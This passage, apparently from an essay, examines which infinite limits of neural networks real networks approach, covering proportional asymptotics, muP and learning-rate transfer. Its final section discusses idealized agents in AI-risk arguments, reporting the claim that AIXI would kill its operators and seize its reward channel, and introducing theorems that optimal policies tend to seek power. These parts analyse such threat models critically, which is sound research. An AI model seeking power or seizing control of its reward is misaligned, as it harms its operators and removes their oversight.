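However, a preference for theorems does not explain everything in the table. Ghorbani and colleagues proved theorems about what kernels cannot do, and Yang and Hu proved that their feature-learning limit exists. Reviewers who liked proofs had as much reason to accept these papers as to accept another convergence result. The preference may explain why so much of the dispute took the form of theorems, but not why some theorists stayed with the kernel limit while others left it.

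The ICLR records in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* could provide better evidence. They include reviews and author replies from 2017 to 2025, which covers the whole history of the kernel limit. Someone could read the reviews of kernel papers submitted after 2018, count how often reviewers asked for a test at a practical width, and check whether papers without one were accepted just as often.

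## Which quantities to hold fixed when taking a limit

Theorists who study infinitely wide networks usually keep the number of training examples fixed while the width grows. This is a separate choice from the parametrization, and it also affects what the limit can explain. Statisticians faced a similar choice in regression. They traditionally let the number of observations n go to infinity with the number of parameters p fixed. Many now use proportional asymptotics, in which both numbers grow while p/n stays the same. (In this section n counts observations, as is usual in statistics, and N stands for the width of a network.)

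### Least squares with many parameters

Suppose each answer is a weighted sum of p inputs plus noise with variance σ², and the inputs are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Least squares chooses the weights that minimize the squared error on n observations. Errors in these weights raise the average squared error on new inputs above σ², and this increase is called the excess error.

To estimate one weight, least squares can use only the part of that input's n values that the other p − 1 inputs cannot reproduce. This part has n − p + 1 independent Gaussian components. The variance of the weight is σ² divided by the sum of their squares, which averages out to σ²/(n − p − 1). Adding up all p weights gives an excess error of

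σ²p/(n − p − 1)

The classical theory treats p as negligible next to n in the denominator, which leaves σ²p/n. If p and n grow with p/n fixed, the exact formula approaches σ²(p/n)/(1 − p/n). The table gives the exact value and both approximations in units of σ².

| Observations n | Parameters p | Classical formula | Exact value | Proportional limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
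| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 9.09 | 9.00 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 4.44 | 4.00 |

With 500 parameters, the classical formula gives half the true error even with a thousand observations. The proportional limit is within about 10% of the true error with as few as 50 observations. It expands as p/n + (p/n)² + (p/n)³ + …, and the classical formula is the first term. The proportional limit therefore already includes the corrections that a classical statistician would have to add one by one.

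Neither limit is right for all research. Koenker (1986), in *Asymptotic Theory and Econometric Practice*, mocked the fixed-p limit by imagining an economist who receives new data every day and re-estimates the same model without ever adding a variable. To see what economists did in practice, he collected 733 wage equations from 156 papers. The number of parameters grew roughly as the fourth root of the sample size, although a few very large samples strongly affected some versions of this estimate.

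Koenker's result counts against holding either the number of parameters p or the ratio p/n fixed as the number of observations n grows. His fitted curve gives about 19 parameters for 1,000 observations and 57 for 100,000, so p/n falls from 0.019 to 0.0006. For least squares with Gaussian inputs, the classical formula would be about 2% too low in the first case and more accurate in the second. It would therefore be accurate enough for wage economists, but not for a geneticist with thousands of variables for a few thousand people.

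### Where the classical results fail

The first warning came from Huber's *Robust Regression* (1973), which let the number of parameters p grow with the number of observations n. In Koenker's account of Huber's argument for least squares, the fitted value for observation i has variance hᵢσ², where hᵢ measures how strongly that observation affects its own fit. The hᵢ sum to p, so their average is p/n. Unless p/n goes to zero, the fitted values as a group do not converge to the true values as n grows. Huber also expanded the behaviour of other estimators in powers of p/n, and the first terms mostly agreed with simulations down to four observations per parameter.

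Forty years later, statisticians found that a large p/n can also change which method is best. If the distribution of the noise is known, classical theory recommends maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. For double-exponential noise, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, this means minimizing the sum of absolute errors. When p/n is close to zero, the resulting weights have half the squared error of those from least squares. But in simulations with 1,000 observations, least squares did better once p/n was large enough, a result that Bean (2013) called "surprising" in *Advances in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*.

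A rough explanation is that the error on a new observation has two sources, the noise in that observation and the combined effect of small errors in all p weights. The combined effect is roughly Gaussian and vanishes in the classical limit, but in the table above it has the same variance as the noise when p/n is 0.5. The total error is then closer to a Gaussian than the noise is, and least squares is the best choice for Gaussian errors. *Optimal M-estimation in high-dimensional regression* (Bean, Bickel and colleagues, 2013) gives an algorithm that computes the best loss function for a given noise distribution and p/n.

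These results concern linear models. Logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome such as heart disease, is more widely used in medicine and the social sciences. It multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the products and converts the total t into a probability, e^t/(1 + e^t). Standard software fits the coefficients by maximum likelihood and uses the classical limit to estimate their errors. Textbooks often describe this use of the limit as reasonably safe with five or ten observations per variable.

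*A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) tested this advice on simulated data with 4,000 observations and 800 inputs. The estimated coefficients clustered around 1.5 times their true values. Ignoring random error, this inflation turns a true probability of 90% into an estimate of 96%. The coefficients of irrelevant inputs had a standard deviation of 4.75, while classical theory predicts 2.66. Tests at the 5% level wrongly flagged 10.8% of irrelevant inputs, and tests at the 0.01% level flagged almost 14 times as many as they should.

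Statisticians had noticed such biases before, but attributed them to small samples and devised corrections of order 1/n. The bias Sur and Candès found does not shrink as n grows with p/n fixed, and they report that such corrections do not produce valid tests in this regime. Their theory predicts the inflation from three equations that depend only on p/n and the overall strength of the signal. With ten observations per input and the same signal strength, it predicts inflation by a factor of 1.1678. The simulations gave 1.1703 for 200 inputs, 1.1687 for 400 and 1.1681 for 800.

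### Why statisticians accepted the new limit

Agreement with simulations of this size was a strong argument for the proportional limit. Lei, Bickel and El Karoui (2016), in *Asymptotics For High Dimensional Regression M-Estimates*, compared the two limits on a much smaller sample. They estimated regression weights from 50 observations, using a loss function that is less sensitive to outliers than squared error. They then approximated the distribution of one weight using 1,000 observations, first with the original number of parameters and then with the original p/n.

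For Gaussian noise and one kind of heavy-tailed noise, holding p/n fixed gave the closer match at every ratio tested. For Cauchy noise, which has far heavier tails, holding p fixed was better at small ratios. Each comparison used only 100 repetitions, so small differences mean little. But the fixed-p approximation got steadily worse as p/n increased, while the accuracy of the fixed-p/n approximation hardly changed.

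Lei and colleagues also help explain why the old limit stayed in use so long. In least squares, the usual adjustment of dividing by n − p instead of n corrects most problems caused by having many parameters. This adjustment does not carry over to other loss functions, and the bootstrap, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, cannot replace it because all its common versions fail when p/n stays positive.

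The proportional limit also includes the classical one as a special case. As p/n goes to zero, the inflation factor of Sur and Candès goes to 1 and their standard deviation approaches the classical value. A statistician therefore loses little accuracy by using the proportional limit where the classical one would have been enough.

The main drawback of proportional limits is that they need stronger assumptions about the inputs. Most proportional results assume that the inputs are Gaussian or similar, while classical theory requires little of them. In high dimensions, such random inputs have nearly equal lengths and are almost perpendicular to one another, which may not be true of real data. Lei and colleagues recommend checking this graphically before relying on the results, and describe a design for comparing groups in which the estimates do not become Gaussian. The assumptions can sometimes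 be relaxed. Sur and Candès found the same inflation with inputs that imitate genetic variants, which take only the values 0, 1 and 2, and *The asymptotic distribution of the MLE in high-dimensional logistic models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2022) extends the theory to correlated Gaussian inputs.

### What the old limit hides

In logistic regression, the maximum-likelihood estimate does not exist if some weighted sum of the inputs separates all the "yes" cases from the "no" cases, because larger coefficients always fit better. Candès and Sur (2020), in *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate*, proved that the estimate stops existing abruptly in the proportional limit, where the number of inputs p and the number of cases n grow with p/n held fixed. When the inputs have no effect on the outcome, the estimate exists if p/n is below ½ and does not if it is above.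 If p is held fixed while n goes to infinity, p/n goes to zero, so this limit does not capture the transition.

Double descent, in which the test error rises, peaks and falls again, is also invisible if p is fixed. We can calculate it exactly for linear regression. Suppose there are 1,000 observations, the answers depend equally on the first 100 inputs, and the signal has the same variance as the noise. The model uses the first p inputs. If p is below 100, the missing inputs act as extra noise. If p is above 1,000, infinitely many choices of weights fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest squared length. Its excess error is

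σ²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1)

The first term is the part of the signal that n observations cannot reveal, and the second is the effect of the noise.

| Inputs used p | Excess error, in units of σ² |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 1.0 |
| 990 | 110 |
| 1,010 | 111 |
| 1,500 | 2.3 |
| 2,000 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 |

The error peaks where the number of parameters equals the number of observations. Near that point, the model can only just fit the noise, and only with very large weights. With more inputs, it can fit the same noise with smaller weights. The classical formula rises from 0.99 to 1.01 between the two worst rows and shows no peak. In this example, the error in the second descent never falls as low as in the first, because the inputs after the first 100 carry no information. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (Deng, 2019) analyses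 the same kind of curve, again as a function of p/n, for classifiers trained by gradient descent.

### When the order of limits matters

The regression example also shows that the limiting excess error depends on how n and p go to infinity. If n goes to infinity first, the excess error goes to zero for every p of at least 100, so it stays zero as p then grows. If p goes to infinity first, the excess error goes to σ², the whole variance of the signal, and stays there as n then grows. If n and p grow together, the limit depends on p/n.

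Two limits commute, meaning that their order does not matter, if convergence in one quantity is uniform in the other. Uniform convergence here would require a single sample size that brings the excess error close to zero for every p from 100 upwards. No such sample size exists, because keeping the error below 0.1σ² takes about 11 observations per parameter, so the required sample size grows with p.

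Whether the width and depth limits commute can depend on the architecture. In the random linear network of L layers discussed earlier, the second moment of the squared output length, divided by the square of its mean, is (1 + 2/N)^L. This ratio goes to 1 if the width N goes to infinity first, to infinity if the depth L does, and to a value in between if both grow with L/N fixed. If each layer instead adds its output, multiplied by 1/√L, to its input, the ratio for a deep network is about e^(4/N), which does not depend on depth. For a thousand layers of a thousand neurons, this is 1.004, compared with 7.4 for the original network. A width that is large enough at one depth is then large enough at any depth, so the limits commute for this quantity.

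Even then, the designer has to choose the multiplier. According to Simon and colleagues, a multiplier of 1/L makes the signal change smoothly from layer to layer in the infinite-depth limit, while 1/√L makes it wander randomly. They cite a 2025 study in which transformers, the architecture behind most language models, reached qualitatively different solutions under the two multipliers. They say it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

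### Letting the dataset grow with the network

The usual infinite-width limit resembles regression with p going to infinity first. If a network has unlimited parameters and a fixed number of examples, it can fit every training answer exactly, as kernel regression does. The limit then gives one test error for each dataset, regardless of model size. But in experiments, the test loss of large models falls as a power law in model size, dataset size and compute. Simon and colleagues therefore think explaining these scaling laws will probably require limits in which model and dataset grow together.

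A fixed dataset is also far from how developers scale their models. Li, in *Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit*, a talk from 2026, gives the cost of training as proportional to

width² × depth × batch size × number of steps

The last two factors multiply to the number of examples processed. Simon and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that this number should grow in proportion to the number of parameters to make the best use of compute. At fixed depth, the number of parameters grows as width², so 16 times the compute is best used by doubling the width, which quadruples the parameters, and training on four times as many examples. The number of examples per neuron then doubles, whereas in the usual infinite-width limit it goes to zero.

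Li suggests that scaling laws might describe how fast networks approach a joint limit of width, depth, data and training steps. He compares this to simulating a moving object in n time steps. The error falls as a power of n, with a smaller exponent if the force on the object changes more irregularly. If networks behave similarly, the exponent of a scaling law would reflect how irregular the limiting problem is. So far this is an analogy, because the full joint limit is technically hard and most work keeps data and training finite.

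With more examples, a network may also need to be wider to come close to its infinite-width limit. For example, a single random linear layer might receive m perpendicular inputs of equal length. At infinite width, the matrix of inner products between their hidden features has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At a width of 10,000, each entry is off by about 0.01. Kernel regression, however, inverts this matrix, and the inverse depends on the matrix's eigenvalues. These all equal 1 at infinite width, but at a finite width N they range from about (1 − √(m/N))² to (1 + √(m/N))².

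| Examples m, at width 10,000 | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 2,500 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 10,000 | close to 0 | 4 |

Ten thousand neurons are enough to measure how similar two inputs are, but too few to invert the table of similarities between ten thousand examples. For deep linear networks with random weights, Li finds that the spread of the eigenvalues depends on depth × examples / width. With ten layers, a width of 10,000 and 10,000 examples, this ratio is 10, although depth divided by width is only 0.001.

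Li also follows such networks through one step of training while depth and width grow in proportion. The inner products between hidden features change by an amount that does not vanish, so the network learns features in this sense. Yet each layer's weight update affects the next layer less than muP requires, and the effects build up over many layers. He concludes that researchers should define feature learning by changes in the inner products rather than in individual neurons. The analysis covers only one step, and his evidence that the best learning rate carries over to larger networks is preliminary.

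### Finding the ratio that matters

Researchers can test a proposed ratio by holding it fixed while they increase all the sizes. In the regression example with p/n = 0.5, the excess error is 1.02σ² for 100 observations, 1.002σ² for 1,000 and 1.0002σ² for 10,000. If they instead hold p²/n fixed, starting from the same 100 observations and 50 parameters, the error drops to 0.05σ² at 10,000 observations and 0.005σ² at a million. A quantity that drifts towards zero or infinity like this depends on some other combination of the sizes.

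Even within one system, the relevant ratio can depend on the quantity being studied. In logistic regression, p/n sets the inflation of the coefficients, but Sur and Candès cite proofs that the estimates follow their classical distribution if p²/n goes to zero, and that the standard test follows its classical distribution if p^(3/2)/n goes to zero. Similarly, the kernels discussed earlier, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, need about d examples to learn linear patterns but a number proportional to d² to learn quadratic ones. The kernel therefore cannot learn quadratic patterns in the limit that holds examples/d fixed, but it can in the limit that holds examples/d² fixed.

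The equivalent test for networks would be to train models at many combinations of width, depth and dataset size, and check whether their losses fall on a single curve when plotted against a ratio such as examples per neuron or examples per parameter.

The choice also depends on which networks are being compared. If engineers want to know whether a wider model would do better on a medical dataset that cannot grow, they can hold the data fixed. If they want to predict the loss of a larger language model that will also train on more text, the limit has to let the data grow at the rate they plan to use.

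## Whether practical networks are close to an infinite limit

Once theorists have chosen which quantities to hold fixed, they know which infinite network to compare a real one with, but they still have to find out whether the two are close. The Discretization Hypothesis of Simon and colleagues is that practical networks are close to their infinite limits.

### The Discretization Hypothesis

When scientists cannot solve a differential equation by hand, they have a computer solve it approximately on a grid of points in space and time. A finer grid reduces the error but takes more computation. Simon and colleagues suggest that width and depth in a neural network are analogous to space and time. On this view, a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, and a larger network does better mainly because its approximation error is smaller.

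Depth gives the simplest example. Suppose a number x passes through a residual network with L layers, and each layer adds 1/L of the current value. The network multiplies x by (1 + 1/L)^L, which is also the result of solving dx/dt = x from time 0 to time 1 with L steps of Euler's method. The exact solution multiplies x by e, or about 2.718. Ten layers give 2.594, a hundred give 2.705 and a thousand give 2.717. For width, the continuous object is the distribution of activity over a whole population of neurons, and a layer of width n resembles a sample of n neurons from it. Simon and colleagues think the learning rate, batch size and dataset size might be understood in the same way.

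They also say the hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that one could not get in any other way. If the hypothesis is right, finite size usually makes a network worse, and its only advantage is to save data, time, memory and computation.

The words "in any other way" make the test hard to fail. For example, a large learning rate steers gradient descent towards regions where the loss curves less sharply, and networks from such regions sometimes do better on new data. Simon and colleagues cite a 2025 result that gradient flow with an added penalty on curvature closely follows the path of several optimizers that use the full dataset at every step, so a continuous system can have the same benefit without discrete steps. The example therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, although the limit is no longer plain gradient flow. If theorists may add a term to the limit whenever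 finite size turns out to help, it is hard to imagine a result that would count against the hypothesis. A precise version would have to restrict which terms they may add.

### Three standards for a limit

"Practical networks are close to the limit" can mean at least three things. The most demanding is that the limit predicts a network's quantities accurately, for example that the loss of a network with 4,000 neurons per layer is within 1% of the infinite network's. A limit can also predict only trends, such as that wider networks do better. Or it may supply only a scaling rule, such as one for changing the learning rate as a network gets wider. A scaling rule can work even if the loss is far from its limiting value, and for reasons other than the ones that led theorists to it.

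In the experiments on realistic tasks, researchers used the widest network they trained as a stand-in for the infinite network, whose loss they did not calculate. Such experiments can show that networks converge as they widen, but not that any theory predicts what they converge to.

### How well networks of different widths agree

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023). A year earlier, Vyas had helped show that real networks improve more with extra data than their kernel limit does. This time the networks used muP, so features change in their infinite-width limit. They trained image classifiers and language models at many widths, usually showing each example only once, and compared the networks throughout training.

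| Task | Width at which the loss nearly matches that of wider networks | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small images | 128 | One pass |
| ImageNet photographs | about 512 | Four passes, with heavily altered copies |
| Wikitext-103, a collection of text | about 4,000 | One pass |

Practical networks are often this wide. GPT-3, for example, has a width of 12,288.

Besides having similar average losses, networks of different widths gave similar scores to the same test image or missing word, and the differences shrank steadily as width grew. Their representations were also similar. In the CIFAR-5m classifiers, the inputs to the neurons followed a bell curve before training and a clearly different distribution afterwards, and the new distribution was almost the same at every width. The kernel limit cannot account for this change, because in that limit the distribution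 stays the same during training.

For CIFAR-5m, the infinite-width limit seems to predict the loss of practical networks numerically, although the evidence uses a wide network in place of the limit itself. For ImageNet and language, it does so only early in training. Later, the narrow network's loss becomes higher than the wide network's, and this happens sooner for narrower networks. The width needed to match the limit therefore grows with the length of training.

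Part of this gap comes from the random initial weights, which matter more in a narrow network. Vyas and colleagues removed that part by averaging the outputs of many narrow networks, but a single wide network still did better than the average. Most of the gap is therefore a systematic disadvantage of narrow networks, and this disadvantage was larger on harder tasks. In a simple model, they traced it to the kernel. The kernels of narrow and wide networks had nearly the same eigenvalues, but in narrow networks more of the target consisted of patterns with small eigenvalues, which take longer to learn. Atanasov and colleagues cite the same experiments when they write that muP networks approach their infinite-width behaviour at practical scales. Their article is not independent confirmation, because they also worked on the 2023 paper.

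Late in training, the loss on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 approached a limiting value as a power of the width n, but the exponent depended on the task and did not match the 1/n scaling that expansions around the feature-learning limit predict. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, later measured a gap to the limit that shrank as n^(−0.52) in a small language model. At that rate, halving the gap takes 3.8 times the width instead of twice. The widest network trained is also a poor stand-in for an infinite one, because a network half as wide would appear to be only 30% as far from the limit as it really is.

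For harder tasks, the limit predicts the trend but not the exact values. Wider networks did better throughout training as long as the data were fresh, but this trend could fail when networks saw the same examples many times. After many passes over 200,000 images, the training loss still depended on width at the largest widths tried, although the test loss did not. With 50,000 images and noise in half of the labels, some ensembles of narrow networks did better on the test data than ensembles of wider ones.

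That last result comes closer than any other in these experiments to falsifying the Discretization Hypothesis. It does not falsify the hypothesis, because labels this noisy are a special case and a wide network might gain the same advantage if its training stopped earlier.

Simon and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which is that practical networks have widths far smaller than their number of training examples. The CIFAR-5m classifier of width 128 was trained on about 39,000 images per unit of width, whereas in the usual limit that ratio is zero. Yet its loss matched that of much wider networks, so having far fewer neurons than examples does not by itself put a network far from the limit. A layer needs many more neurons than examples if the network must fit every example separately, as kernel regression does, but a network trained on each image only once does not need to do that.

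### Why the learning rate settles before the loss

With muP, a small model's learning rate can be reused on a large one, even at widths where the loss is still far from its limit. Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024) treat this as a puzzle in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, because the best learning rate behaves as if the network had reached its limit even though extra width still improves the network.

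They argue that the learning rate depends on the sharpness, which is the loss's greatest curvature in any direction, and that the sharpness settles early. In a direction with curvature λ, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If η is larger than 2/λ, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. The sharpness therefore limits the learning rate, whatever happens in the other directions.

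Noci and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and used a width of 4,096 to approximate infinite width. Under muP, the sharpness rose to about the same level at every width, and the remaining differences from the widest network shrank during training. The difference in loss grew at least as fast as the 0.6th power of training time, and the difference in the largest eigenvalue of the NTK grew as the square of training time. Under the kernel parametrization, the sharpness fell with width and the best learning rate did not transfer. They reproduced some of these results with larger image models and with GPT-2. This is good evidence that different quantities in one network can be at very different distances from their limits, but weaker evidence that stable sharpness causes learning rate transfer, since the two might have a common cause.

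Ghosh and colleagues worked out how quickly the best learning rate has to settle for transfer to be worthwhile. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola in the learning rate, so a rate that is off by b raises the loss by an amount roughly proportional to b². Suppose the gap in the loss shrinks as n^(−α) and the error in the best rate as n^(−β). The extra loss from using the small model's rate then shrinks as n^(−2β), which is faster than the gap in the loss if β is greater than α/2. They prove that this is also the condition under which, given enough compute, tuning a small model and then training a large one beats using the same compute to tune a large model directly.

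With α = 0.52, β only has to exceed 0.26. In Ghosh and colleagues' four-layer language model, trained with Adam, the learning rate tuned at width 128 remained almost optimal up to width 2,048. To explain this, they split the loss reduction at each training step into contributions from different directions in each layer's weights. The 60 largest contributions supplied most of the reduction and hardly varied with width. The remaining directions accounted for the advantage of wider networks, but the best learning rate depended little on them. Ghosh and colleagues call this evidence qualitative, because measuring the exponents in a realistic model would take too much computation.

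They also found cases where transfer fails under muP. In one, a network classified points in 64 dimensions as inside or outside a sphere, and its best learning rate kept drifting as width grew, about as slowly as the bound set by the loss allows. On another artificial task, the best rate jumped at a width of 8,192, so a rate tuned on a smaller network would have been a poor choice. With Muon, a newer optimizer, the learning rate tuned for the language model at width 128 was no longer good enough at large widths. Transfer therefore depends on the data and the optimizer, and the existence of a feature-learning limit does not guarantee it.

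The theorems so far cover simpler networks. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) covers deep linear networks trained by gradient descent, whose loss after any number of steps is a polynomial in the learning rate. It proves that the best rate approaches a fixed value as width grows, but Ghosh and colleagues point out that this convergence alone does not make transfer useful. Longer training makes the problem harder. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) examines what ensures fast transfer when width and training length grow together, and describes the theory of this case as limited.

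Learning-rate transfer is evidence that the limit gives a good rule, and it suggests that the limit also gives the right values for the learning rate and the sharpness. We can infer little from it about the loss, which can be far from its limit in the same network.

### Weight decay as a rival explanation

How much muP contributes to learning rate transfer is disputed. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice* that muP's scaling of the updates soon becomes wrong in long training runs, and that weight decay corrects it.

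Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. In common software, this fraction is the learning rate times a coefficient, so it falls when muP lowers the learning rate for a wider network. With independent weight decay, the fraction stays the same. Several groups had found that muP transfers learning rates well only with independent weight decay, but nobody had a satisfactory explanation.

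Kosson and colleagues start from the goal of muP, which is for each step to change a layer's output by the same percentage at every width. That percentage is the relative change in the weights multiplied by an alignment ratio, which measures how much better the update lines up with the layer's inputs than the existing weights do. muP assumes that this ratio grows as the square root of the width. After some training, the shrinkage from weight decay balances the growth from the updates, and the relative change in the weights settles at a value proportional to the square root of the fraction by which weight decay shrinks them at each step. The table shows the effects of making a network 16 times wider, with every entry relative to the narrow network.

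| Stage of training | Relative change in the weights | Alignment ratio | Relative change in the layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, either kind of weight decay | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| Later, standard weight decay | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Later, independent weight decay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The alignment ratios in the two lower rows come from experiments. In LLaMA-type language models with up to a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens (pieces of text), the ratio soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, muP's reduction of the updates was a mistake, and independent weight decay cancelled it.

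The likely reason is the size of the batch, the set of examples that the optimizer averages over in each step. The update from one token strongly changes the layer's response to that token, because the update is a multiple of the token's input. It changes the response to any other token by a random amount, smaller by a factor of about the square root of the width. The random effects from all the other tokens in a batch combine to about the square root of the batch size times the effect of one. With a width of 2,048 and the 1,048,576 tokens per batch that Kosson and colleagues used, this combined effect would be about 23 times the effect of the token's own update if the tokens were unrelated. It would be zero in the infinite-width limit with a fixed batch size.

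On this account, the lasting benefit of muP's scaling is that it keeps the first updates small, as warmup does by raising the learning rate gradually. When Kosson and colleagues replaced the scaling with an exponential warmup, the learning rate could again transfer well, although the warmup sometimes needed tuning and high rates were less stable. A longer linear warmup did not work as well. Their image classifiers did not need the extra warmup.

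These results make successful transfer weaker evidence that practical networks are close to the infinite-width limit, because in long runs the rule works only when something else overrides it. They do not refute the Discretization Hypothesis. A limit in which the batch grows with the width might describe the later stages correctly, and the aim of changing representations equally at every width came from infinite-width theory. The results are also consistent with the agreement across widths that Vyas and colleagues found, since in language models that agreement was closest early in training too.

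### Two infinite depths

A practical residual network can be compared with two different infinite-depth limits, depending on which of the two usual factors scales down each layer's contribution. If L is the number of layers, then as L grows, the signal follows an ordinary differential equation with a factor of 1/L and a stochastic differential equation with a factor of 1/√L.

The factor also determines how much each layer learns. Training changes the layers in a coordinated way, so their learned contributions tend to add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a network with 100 layers has to change its final representation by 1. With a factor of 1/100, each layer's own output must change by 1. With a factor of 1/10, it must change by only 0.1, and by even less in a deeper network. Under the 1/√L rule, each layer therefore becomes lazier as depth grows, even though the network as a whole keeps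 learning.

This matters most when each residual block contains several layers of weights. A block with one layer is linear in its weights however far they move, but a block with several is not, so keeping it close to its starting point removes part of what it could learn. Noci and colleagues' experiments fit this reasoning. Under the 1/√L rule with one layer per block, the sharpness was nearly the same at different depths and the learning rate transferred. With several layers per block, the sharpness varied with depth and the learning rate did not transfer. Transformer blocks have several layers, which could help explain why the two factors lead transformers to different solutions.

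A 50-layer transformer belongs to both sequences, so it does not determine which infinite network it approximates. Each limit has a different rule for adding layers, and agreement with one rule at a few depths is not enough to show that the hypothesis holds for depth.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Vyas and colleagues caution that their results hold for a fixed length of training. Large language models do not meet that condition, because developers train wider models on more text. The most informative experiment would measure how the width needed to come within a set margin of the limiting loss, for example 1%, grows with the number of training tokens. Suppose this width grows as the p-th power of the number of tokens. At fixed depth, compute-optimal training increases the number of tokens in proportion to the square of the model's width, so the width needed grows as the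 2p-th power of the actual width. Models therefore get closer to the limit as they grow if p is below ½, and move away from it if p is above ½.

Existing measurements leave the second possibility open. Suppose the gap in the loss grew as the 0.6th power of training time, as in Noci and colleagues' image classifier, and shrank with width as n^(−0.52), as in Ghosh and colleagues' language model. Keeping the gap constant would then require width to grow as the 1.15th power of training time (p = 1.15). A model trained on four times the data would need to be about five times as wide, so doubling its width would not be enough. These exponents come from different tasks and small networks, so they don't provide an estimate of p for a large model, but the calculation shows that greater width alone does not guarantee closeness to the limit. To measure p, researchers could train language models at widths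 from 256 to 8,192 on several amounts of text and estimate the limiting loss by extrapolation instead of using the widest model. They could then check the fit against a still wider model that was left out of it.

The same runs could test the explanations of learning-rate transfer if researchers also varied the batch size and the kind of weight decay. If Kosson and colleagues are right, the learning rate should transfer well under muP with standard weight decay when the batch contains fewer tokens than the width, and badly when it contains many more. If independent weight decay restored transfer without making the sharpness agree across widths, that would count against Noci and colleagues' explanation. For depth, researchers could train transformers under both factors, doubling the number of layers each time, and see which factor makes the loss and the representations stop changing after fewer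 doublings.

Researchers looking for the falsifying benefit should start with repeated data, where the trend has already failed once. They would need to find tasks on which a narrow model beats a wide one even when both use their best settings. They would then try to give the wide model the same advantage by stopping training earlier, adding noise or increasing weight decay. The hypothesis would be hard to defend if all such remedies failed on many ordinary tasks.

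Current models would need further runs because they can grow in more ways than width and depth. Simon and colleagues list the number and size of attention heads, the context length, and the number and size of the "experts" in models that send each token through only some of their parts. AI companies may already have some of the data. Kosson and colleagues report that Llama 4's developers used an internal technique for scaling learning rates, that Grok-2's configuration files suggest its developers used muP, and that the GPT-4 report cites a muP paper. Companies that choose settings this way have to train small versions of their large models, and they could use the losses from those runs to start measuring p.

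## Perfectly optimal agents in arguments about AI risk

Many arguments about the dangers of AI also rely on a limit. Their proponents consider what an agent would do if it maximized its objective perfectly or had unlimited computation, and they expect very capable AI systems to behave similarly. Like theorists of infinitely wide networks, they have to say which sequence of real systems approaches the ideal and which of its properties those systems come to share.

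### Unlimited computation and coherent preferences

AIXI, a mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, takes the idealization furthest. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and discards those that contradict what it has seen so far. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward across these weighted programs.

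No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs of at most ℓ bits and runs each for at most t steps. Its computing time is about t × 2^ℓ for every action. For programs of up to 100 bits, the length of about 12 characters of text, that is already about 10³⁰ × t. Faster computers would therefore approach AIXI extremely slowly, and AI companies do not build their systems this way. The AI safety researcher Alexander Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), agrees that AIXI would kill its operators and take control of its own reward. But he considers this irrelevant in practice because, as far as he knows, AIXI is not the limit of any real system that reinforcement learning produces.

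Coherence arguments lead to a similar ideal without assuming a particular design. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for any swap it prefers. After three swaps it has the fruit it started with and three cents less. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as if it assigned each outcome a numerical utility and maximized the expected utility. Some people concluded that advanced AI would avoid this kind of waste and therefore pursue goals single-mindedly.

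Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, rejects the last step. Whatever an agent does, some utility function gives that exact history a 1 and every other history a 0. The fruit trader who went round in a circle and a robot that twitches at random both maximize such a function perfectly, so maximizing some utility function rules out no behaviour. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts this reasoning as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes the connection as a pressure, because an agent that wastes things it cares about has a reason to become more consistent.

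The pressure toward coherence that Grace describes acts only on agents that care about something they can waste, such as fruit or money. An agent that values one particular history, even one that involves going in circles, wastes nothing by following it. So the coherence arguments must also assume something about what AI systems will want, which does not follow from perfect consistency.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

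In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) add such an assumption and prove a theorem about what most goals have in common. They study Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones.

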